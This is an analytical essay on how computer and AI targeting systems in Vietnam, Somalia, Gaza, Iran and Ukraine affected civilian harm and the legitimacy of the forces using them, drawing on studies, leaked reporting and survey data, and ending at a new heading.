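The rounding created a natural experiment. In a simplified example where each hamlet has a single score, a hamlet scoring 3.51 is rounded to 4, or B, while one scoring 3.49 is rounded to 3, or C. The two hamlets are almost identical, but the one scoring 3.49 is more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin explain in their VoxEU summary that planners saw only the rounded scores because the computer did not save the exact ones. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the exact scores from the original probabilities and from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM.

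The table shows the approximate chance, in a given month, that bombs or shells hit a populated part of the area around a hamlet.

| Dividing line | Share of hamlets near this line | Chance just above the line | Chance just below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (4.5) | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| B and C (3.5) | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| C and D (2.5) | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| D and E (1.5) | 3% | 55% | 75% |

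Planners evidently paid no attention to the difference between a C and a D. If bombing caused the later differences between hamlets, there should therefore be little difference at the line between C and D. Dell and Querubin find that the effects on security were indeed concentrated at the other three lines, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

The study uses whether a hamlet was below a line as an instrumental variable for bombing. Across all four lines, being just below one raised the share of months in which a hamlet was bombed by 4.4 percentage points, measured from the next quarter until the Americans withdrew. The average hamlet was bombed in 26 per cent of months. The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of going from no bombing to that average, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

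| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Active Viet Cong political cadres | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

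Guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so an increase in these squads suggests that local people joined the insurgency. Regular Viet Cong units could increase simply because fighters arrived from elsewhere.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Being just below a line increased bombing by only 4.4 percentage points, so each estimate is a small observed difference multiplied by about six. For guerrilla squads, the observed difference was probably four or five points. Multiplying it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing, which may not be true if the first bombs reduce people's loyalty the most. The evidence on attacks and civic organisations is also weaker, because the ranges for both estimates include zero. Dell and Querubin's summary measure, which combines many questions about security, is more reliable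 than any single row. It shows that average bombing made a hamlet 17 points less likely to be in the more secure of two groups.

### The 1969 test and the neighbours

The comparison would be misleading if hamlets just below a line were already worse off in some hidden way. The system's trial period in 1969 offers a test, because the computer calculated ratings that year but nobody sent them to the planners. If hidden differences explained the later bombing, hamlets just below a line in 1969 should also have been hit more often. They were hit 1.6 percentage points less often in the following quarter, a difference well within the margin of error.

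Dell and Querubin also found that hamlets on either side of the lines had suffered similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks since 1964. The rating had no immediate effect on where ground troops, naval forces, local militias or development teams went. These findings make bombing the most likely cause of the later differences, although the main measure of bombing also includes artillery fire.

The advisers who answered the 169 questions could have distorted the results, for example by reporting more insurgents to justify a strike. But separate opinion surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers also found that people in hamlets below the line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the local police.

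Bombing one hamlet might also have made its neighbours safer by frightening them into rejecting the Viet Cong, or pushed fighters into their area. Dell and Querubin found few effects on places within ten kilometres or in the same Viet Cong administrative district. The effects they did find mostly went in the same direction as those on the bombed hamlet. This does not rule out effects in distant cities like those some studies found in Pakistan.

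Like the weekly comparisons in Pakistan, this one misses any effect of expecting an attack, because families on both sides of a line knew that American aircraft might attack them. It shows the effect of more bombing during a very large campaign, not how South Vietnam would have fared without any bombing.

### How a low rating could make itself true

In the quarter after a hamlet's score fell below a cutoff, bombing made its security worse. The advisers recorded this in their answers, the computer then gave the hamlet a lower score, and planners became more likely to bomb it again.

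Suppose two hamlets' scores differ by 0.02, at 3.49 and 3.51, and neither score would change without bombing. The hamlet at 3.49 is graded C, and an air strike kills several residents. Some of their relatives form a guerrilla squad, and by the next quarter the score has fallen to 2.9. Another strike helps the Viet Cong set up a tax collector, and the score falls to 2.4, which is graded D. The hamlet's monthly chance of being hit is now about 50 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the other hamlet, which is still graded B.

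The actual records show similar persistence. Being below a line increased the share of months with a strike by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, and by an average of 4.4 points over the rest of the American war. Dell and Querubin attribute this to feedback between bombing and ratings. Planners returning to places already on their lists could also explain some of it, but the measured decline in security makes feedback a convincing explanation.

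This kind of feedback makes a rating hard to check. Some hamlets would have guerrilla squads only because the military had acted on their C rating. An officer who looked up hamlets rated C a year earlier would find that many now had squads, and might conclude that the computer had identified dangerous places.

### What the results say about legitimacy

Paying taxes and joining civic organisations are closer measures of legitimacy than attacks are, because they involve some cooperation with the government. Dell and Querubin think that bombing widened the gap in political legitimacy between the government and the Viet Cong. This is plausible, but schools can close and tax collection can stop without residents changing their minds about the government's right to rule. Bombs can destroy a school, and a tax collector may stop visiting a hamlet because guerrillas would kill him.

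The opinion surveys included too few hamlets near the rounding thresholds to show how bombing affected attitudes to Americans. Dell and Querubin instead compare two neighbouring military regions. The Marines, who commanded the northern one, put small units in villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army relied more on firepower. People in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans and 14 points more likely to be fully confident in the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding, because the surveyed places were up to 100 kilometres from the boundary and could have differed in other ways.

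### Why shelling seemed to work in Chechnya

An earlier study, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011), also found that bombing helped the Viet Cong. It examined more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969, before the new ratings reached the planners. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully controlled in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed that month.

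The American military may have bombed the places where it was already losing, so Kocher and colleagues used Viet Cong control in July and August as an instrument for bombing in September, while accounting for control in September itself. This works only if a hamlet's situation in the summer did not affect control in December in any other way. Dell and Querubin doubt that, and they are probably right, since a network of supporters from July could still be recruiting in December. The rounding of the computer score therefore gives much stronger evidence, though the agreement between the two studies is reassuring.

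Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist insurgents. The study covers 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base that fired at random times to make it dangerous for insurgents to move around. At the other base, the main causes were drunken soldiers and accidents. Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled, and compared insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others:

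(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51

This is a reduction of about 24 per cent. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages, and the strikes that killed people were also followed by fewer attacks.

Kocher and colleagues suggest that the two wars look different partly because Lyall counted attacks while they measured control. Insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack there, so a fall in attacks can mean that they have won. This warning rightly applies to any study that counts attacks, including studies of drone strikes, but it probably does not explain the Chechen result. By 2005, the insurgents had fewer than 1,000 fighters, down from an estimated 10,000 to 12,000, so they are unlikely to have taken over the shelled villages. The length of the studies does not explain the difference either, because Dell and Querubin found that security worsened within a single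 quarter.

How the insurgents were organised is a better explanation. Chechen fighters mostly belonged to small groups based in their own villages, so neighbours who feared more shelling could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a national hierarchy and outside support, and a village could not easily resist them. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

The overall level of violence may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes research by the scholar Zhukov, who used data on Chechnya from 2000 to 2012 and on 71 other countries to argue that moderate repression provokes rebels while very heavy repression can suppress them. Vietnam fits this theory poorly, because the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of the South and bombing still helped the insurgents. Lyall also warns against inferring who wins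 a war from what happens in 90 days.

### What carries over to precise weapons and modern software

The size of the effects in Vietnam is not a good guide to the size of the effects of drone strikes. Half of the bombs dropped by one common American bomber landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target, far enough to miss a guerrilla camp and hit a family. A modern missile is far more accurate and is usually aimed at a person, a car or a building. If the backlash in Vietnam came mainly from civilian deaths, more accurate weapons should reduce it, as long as they are aimed at the right people.

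The result is more relevant to targets that software adds to a list than to targets that would be bombed anyway. Planners would have bombed a known Viet Cong headquarters whatever its hamlet's rating, so the estimates reflect only the places where a slightly lower rating changed the decision. Dell and Querubin think such cases are most common when a military increases its air strikes faster than its intelligence. A program that produces targets faster than analysts can investigate them could create the same problem, even with very accurate missiles. The targets added last would also tend to have the weakest evidence.

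Feedback can also occur with any weapon that changes the data used to choose later targets. Civilians near the drone strikes in Yemen, for example, changed how they called and travelled. A program that looks for suspicious calls and journeys might give frightened civilians higher scores. Its designers could reduce this risk by accounting for recent strikes, or by checking a random sample of people with low scores as well as high scores. The Vietnam study shows that feedback happened with one system, but not how common it is in newer ones.

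The study also does not show how people react to a computer's involvement. The same program rated hamlets on both sides of each cutoff, and residents had no practical way to learn the ratings. The hamlets differed in how often bombs fell near them. The effects would presumably have been the same if a colonel had drawn up the same target list by hand.

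## AI targeting in Somalia, Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The computer in Vietnam rated whole hamlets, while militaries now have software that can pick out a single truck in drone footage, estimate whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, and propose a hundred or more targets a day. Most public information about its use in Somalia, Gaza, Iran and Ukraine comes from leaks and interviews, because armed forces rarely disclose which strikes involved AI.

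The effect of AI on resentment cannot be separated from the effect of heavy bombing in any of these wars, because the software came with more strikes, looser rules or a full-scale war, any of which could anger people by itself. Residents also rarely know whether a program helped to choose the house next door as a target.

### From sensor to strike

Choosing a target usually involves several programs. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes the process in six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage, through a fictional story about a man called Christo.

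Some programs detect objects. People label thousands of images of trucks, for example, and a program learns which pixel patterns match the label, so it can mark likely trucks in new footage. Other programs flag changes between satellite images. In the story, they flag unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. In a step called data fusion, a decision support system then puts these detections on one screen with phone locations, intercepted messages and camera footage.

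Christo's phone enters the area around the community centre and sends a text. A program's translation of the text includes the words "launching soon". Another program has given every resident a risk score from 1 to 10, based on their calls, contacts and movements. Christo scores 7, the minimum for the system to classify someone as an enemy fighter. About 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts belong to the enemy army, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. All of this could equally be true of a fighter's brother or a man who delivers bread to the base.

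The analyst can still reject the score, the commander can decline to send a drone, and whoever approves the strike can call it off. But Christo's analyst has three minutes, cannot read the dialect of the original message, and confirms the score before reviewing all the evidence. The commander then receives a report that a person has already approved, and a second or third approval adds little if everyone is relying on the same output.

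Scoring a whole population also produces many false alarms, because most people are not fighters. Imagine a town of 100,000 adults, 1,000 of them fighters, and a program that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 2 per cent of everyone else:

fighters flagged = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

civilians flagged = 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

More than two-thirds of the people on the list are civilians. A commander can raise the score needed to get onto it, which would usually remove many civilians but also some fighters. Someone has to set that score and decide how many mistakes to accept, however good the program is.

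### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google was its first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines video, radar, satellite images and text, and helps officers identify targets from them. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017.

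The number of strikes that used Maven in those countries is still classified, but its role in one strike is now public. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm, then opened a second review and never released the results.

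The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a person mistakenly judged it to be a threat. But if the software had missed the vehicle too, the three men would probably have got home. Better detection can therefore put civilians in more danger if the people who receive the detections cannot tell whom they are looking at.

The evidence for Somalia is a comparison by Airwars of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. There is no similar account of an individual strike there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of this table is derived from them.

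| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

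The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is less certain. With numbers this small, a difference of six or seven percentage points could easily be chance.

The comparison also assumes that the earlier period shows what would have happened without Maven, but several other things changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Officials at the American command for Africa (AFRICOM) explained the increase differently. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), they say that Somali forces had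 become more capable and had learned to gather more information after raids, which helped them develop more targets.

Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI. The looser rules also came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes the old rules with the new. Comparing only those nine months with the years that followed would avoid this mixing, but it would leave few strikes to compare. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to gather enough cases to establish AI's role while the Pentagon keeps its use of AI secret.

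The figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians, but they do not rule it out either, because looser rules might have caused even more harm without the software. Manson's book reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate at detecting objects in new terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. But their first training footage came from Somalia, so they may have been more accurate there.

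Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while the United States has confirmed five deaths. The range includes only incidents that the United States has confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. This probably explains why its minimum is below the table's 104 deaths, even though those cover only four years.

*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Later strikes will therefore be harder to check.

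There is very little evidence of how Somalis have reacted. Dominican Republic Post's *The human cost of surging US air strikes in Somalia* (2026) describes a mother, Maryam Haji Abdi Guled, whose son was left with shrapnel in his body after a suspected American strike in the south. One family's experience cannot show whether Somalis mostly blame the United States, their own government or al-Shabaab insurgents, let alone whether software affects whom they blame.

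### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army has used two well-known recommendation systems in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender proposes people to target. Most of the detail about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian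 deaths for each junior militant it killed.

The army disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and says analysts must examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites later reporting by *The Washington Post* and concludes that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. It argues that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

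Both sides agree that Lavender supplied information about individuals and that people approved the strikes, which makes these AI-mediated decisions. They disagree about how much checking the approval involved, and outsiders cannot settle that without the army's records. If the officers are right about the number of civilian deaths the army would accept, much of the harm did not depend on Lavender's accuracy, because a missile that hits the right man at home in the evening also kills whoever is there with him.

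Gospel seems to have mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, said its system for producing targets generated 100 a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. The air force used to run out of targets within days, but it could now continue for as long as it had bombs.

Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, without separating civilians from fighters. No published count shows how many of the dead were killed in strikes that began with a software recommendation.

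Palestinian opinion is better documented than opinion in the other three wars. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research repeatedly asked people whether Hamas had been right to launch its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Survey | Gaza | West Bank |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2023 | 57% | 82% |
| March 2024 | 71% | 71% |
| May–June 2024 | 57% | 73% |
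| September 2024 | 39% | 64% |
| May 2025 | 37% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 44% | 59% |

In Gaza, approval of Hamas's decision to attack rose during the first months of bombing and then fell by almost half. It was usually higher in the West Bank, where people suffered far less bombing. The simplest interpretation is that Gazans first rallied behind Hamas and later judged its decision by the harm the war had done to them. That would count against the theory that each bomb adds support for the insurgents, but it does not mean Israel gained legitimacy. A woman who has lost her home may think both that Hamas made a terrible mistake and that Israel had no right to bomb her street.

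The March 2024 figure for Gaza is disputed. The Israeli army published documents that it said came from Hamas and showed that Hamas had falsified the results, more than doubling the real level of support. The research centre denied this and said its own checks had found no sign of manipulation. Without that survey, the early rise is no longer clear, but approval in Gaza still falls from 57 per cent to below 40. Interviewers also could not reach parts of northern Gaza in some survey rounds.

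None of these surveys can separate the effect of Lavender or Gospel from that of hunger, displacement and tens of thousands of deaths. Everyone in Gaza lived through the same war, so there is no comparable group that the army bombed without such software. If AI did affect opinion, it may have done so only by increasing the number of strikes. Israel might have faced the same anger if it had hired a thousand more analysts to find the same targets.

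### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces carried out about 13,500 strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Central Command, which directed the American campaign, used Maven extensively and got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven did not necessarily find all the targets, though. Information about an air base that had been on American maps for decades might have passed through the system, but the United States would have bombed the base anyway.

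On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that they killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. Early reports put the toll higher. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives at least 175 deaths and attributes the strike to an American "targeting error". *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

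Bloomberg has published the most detailed account of AI's role, based on sources involved in the military's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to the sources, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts.

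On this account, the original mistake was relying on an old record, which militaries did long before they had AI. In 1999, American planners relied on outdated maps and databases and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Software makes a difference if it turns more records into targets in a day than people can check. An analyst who spends an hour on a site may notice children in the yard, but one who must approve a long list in minutes might never open the photographs. It is not yet clear how much the old record, Maven's speed and the missing specialists each contributed to the mistake at Minab.

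David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg also describes a human process that Maven informed. That makes the Minab strike an AI-mediated decision, but we can't tell from this whether the person who approved it had any reason or time to doubt the recommendation.

The United States has been slow to explain the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July, and the Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) notes that the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. It will be hard for the United States to make amends while it withholds the findings.

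There is little good evidence of what Iranians think of the strike. People who answer a telephone poll may fear that the government is listening, and online surveys mostly reach volunteers who know how to get around censorship. Even with a reliable poll, it would be hard to separate opinions about Minab from opinions about the rest of the war. A father who lost a daughter there might blame the Americans for firing, his own government for the conflict, or both, without ever having heard of Maven.

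### Ukraine and a drone that may have chosen for itself

The systems in Somalia, Gaza and Iran gave recommendations to people. Some Ukrainian software works similarly. Kahn and colleagues list three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations. But reports attribute deaths in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, in July 2026 to a Russian drone operating autonomously. If the reports are right, no person approved that attack, and the drone was a fully autonomous weapon.

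It is difficult to prove whether a person or software chose a drone's target. Many drones in Ukraine use AI only for the last part of the flight. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it if jamming cuts the radio link. Investigators who find an AI processor in the wreckage learn what the drone might have been able to do, but not whether an operator had already chosen the target. To find that out, they would need the drone's stored software and flight data, or recordings that show whether anyone was controlling it by radio.

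In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The distinction between autonomous strikes and strikes that people approve can be unclear in practice. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, even though people approved it.

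Researchers are unlikely to learn much from the deaths in Zaporizhzhia about how autonomy affects legitimacy. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that the share of Ukrainians with a good opinion of Russia fell from 34 per cent just before the 2022 invasion to 2 per cent three months later. With so little goodwill left, no survey of attitudes to Russia could detect the effect of removing a drone's operator. Researchers might learn more by asking people in frontline towns whether they fear autonomous drones more than piloted ones, and whether they behave differently when they hear an autonomous one.

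The difference between recommending a target and attacking it also affects which systems new rules would cover. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Bot Mutiny notes that the United Nations definition requires one system both to select a target and to strike it, so Maven would fall outside the rules.

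### Whether people overrule the software

Human approval protects civilians only if the people who give it can recognise a bad recommendation. People may rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

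Each person used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or to the enemy. They had either ten or seven seconds, and the aircraft were partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people had enough information to check the AI's advice themselves.

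| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. In the trials where it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

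Skill may explain some of the gap in the raw figures. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the source was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had undergone extensive testing.

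Both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This may overstate their distrust of AI, since anyone who kept their first answer out of confidence would also count as rejecting the advice. But ignoring software can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its answer.

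The experiment's results on training are encouraging, but the cadets' task was much easier than targeting in a war. They judged ten aircraft in about twelve minutes, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also had the evidence they needed in front of them. A careful, sceptical officer reviewing the school in Minab could still have found only the outdated record that Maven had used. To catch that mistake, the officer would have needed a different source, such as a recent photograph or a colleague whose job was to look for schools.

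Making the software more accurate may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 500 good recommendations will probably look less carefully at the next one. The experiment also could not test what happens when software misses something, such as when it fails to warn that a building is full of families and nobody thinks to check.

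### Fewer mistakes per strike, many more strikes

There is a serious case that AI will reduce harm to civilians. People make terrible mistakes without it, as when drone crews in Kabul mistook water containers for explosives. Software does not tire after watching a car for eight hours, and it could check every proposed target against recent satellite images, school registers and hospital lists. After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. A program that flagged every site with a playground would have been very valuable on the first day of the war. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

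The first argument against targeting software is that militaries have mostly used it to find more targets and attack them sooner. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, an American army corps using Maven needed about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The army could use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly, or to attack a hundred times as many. Bad data can then spread through the system faster than anyone corrects it, and strikes can change the data used to select later targets, as they did in Vietnam.

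Both sides could be right about their main claim, because the harm depends on two numbers:

harmful strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that harm civilians

| Strikes | Share that harm civilians | Harmful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

In the second row, AI has halved the risk to civilians from each strike, but there are ten times as many strikes, so five times as many harm civilians. To keep that number the same, the share of strikes that harm civilians would have to fall to a tenth of its original level, or 2 per cent. In Somalia, strikes increased 2.4 times after Maven arrived, so the share would have had to fall from about 14 per cent to 6, but it seems to have risen. In a war on the scale of Iran's, even a share of 1 per cent would mean 135 strikes that harmed civilians.

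The calculation changes if the army would have carried out all 1,000 strikes anyway. At the old rate, 200 of them would have harmed civilians, so AI would have prevented 100 of those incidents. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI adds strikes or improves ones that would have happened without it. Kochavi's figures suggest that software added a great many targets in Gaza. In Iran, the United States might have hit many of the same bases and missile sites with older methods, but more slowly. A faster campaign could also end a war sooner, although there is little sign of that in Gaza or Somalia.

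The share of strikes that harm civilians and the total number of such strikes probably matter in different ways to the people being bombed. A low share supports the sense of safety that selective violence needs, but the number of bereaved families depends on the total. An increase from 20 harmful strikes to 100 could cause innocent deaths in villages that had never had one, even if the share fell in the military's own statistics.

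## How people respond when a machine decides on force or punishment

People judge an authority partly by how it reaches its decisions, which the psychologist Tom Tyler calls procedural justice. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who felt that officials had treated them fairly were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate, even if they had lost a case or paid a fine. People who considered the authorities legitimate also reported breaking the law less often.

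In Tyler's theory, people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when officials listen to their side, apply the same rules to everyone, treat them with respect and give reasons.

Field trials support the theory only in part. In Queensland, Australia, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had police follow a script at a randomly chosen half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations. The officers explained why they were stopping cars, asked drivers for their views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. A similar trial in Scotland, by MacQueen and Bradford (2015), did not improve drivers' views of the police and seems to have left drivers slightly less satisfied.

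### What automation removes and what it might improve

A man who is speeding because his wife is in labour can explain this to a police officer who stops him, and the officer may let him go. A speed camera records the offence before he can explain, although he may be able to appeal weeks later. The camera cannot show him respect, but being spared insults matters to people who expect an officer to be rude or violent.

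Automation can make the reasons for a decision harder to get, depending on the software. A notice that gives a car's speed as 94 kilometres an hour in an 80 zone is a better explanation than many officers give. A risk score built from hundreds of phone records may be impossible to explain, and an army or police force will often want to keep the scoring method secret.

Automated systems are most likely to improve on police by applying the same rules to everyone. Using location data from Lyft drivers in Florida, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found that police were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to cite minority drivers for speeding than white drivers travelling at the same speed. A camera would not make that distinction, but its results can still be unequal. ProPublica found in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago had received camera tickets at about twice the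 rate of those in white areas, partly because wide, fast roads run through those neighbourhoods.

Automation takes much less away from someone facing a remote strike than from someone at a checkpoint or police station, who can at least argue with somebody there. A drone crew already gives the people it watches no warning, reasons or hearing, so there is hardly any procedural justice to lose. Replacing the crew with software could still change how often strikes hit the wrong person.

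Fair procedures may also matter less to people who regard the authority as an outsider. Huo, Smith, Tyler and Lind (1996) studied workers in an ethnically mixed organisation and found that those who identified with it judged supervisors largely by how they treated people, while those who identified only with their own ethnic group cared more about what they got. A villager who thinks a foreign army should not be in his country may care more about whether it kills his neighbours than about how it chooses its targets.

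### When Americans prefer the autonomous drone

Most experiments on military AI ask members of the public to judge an imaginary strike. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) told 999 American adults about a United Nations mission against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, the commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone. Respondents said which drone the commander should use.

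Among respondents who were not told how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone over the remote-controlled one. Other respondents read that the risk was equal, or that it was higher for the remote-controlled drone. The table's figures for these respondents are estimates, calculated by applying the study's odds ratios to the 7 per cent.

| Information about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
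|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 66% |

For example, 7 per cent means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. The odds about double, to 0.15 or 13 per cent, when respondents learn that the risks are equal. They then rise about tenfold when the autonomous drone is modestly safer. The last step, from modestly to much safer, is small enough to be due to chance.

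Much of the opposition therefore seems to come from a belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But this belief doesn't explain all of the opposition, because a large majority still preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal.

Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less willing to use one.

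The large shift in favour of autonomous drones depends on respondents believing the error rates. Participants in an experiment have little reason to doubt them, but people in a bombed village would have good reason to distrust figures from the army that bombed them. Respondents also could not call off the strike, so even someone who opposed the whole operation had to choose a drone.

### Who gets the blame for a machine's mistake

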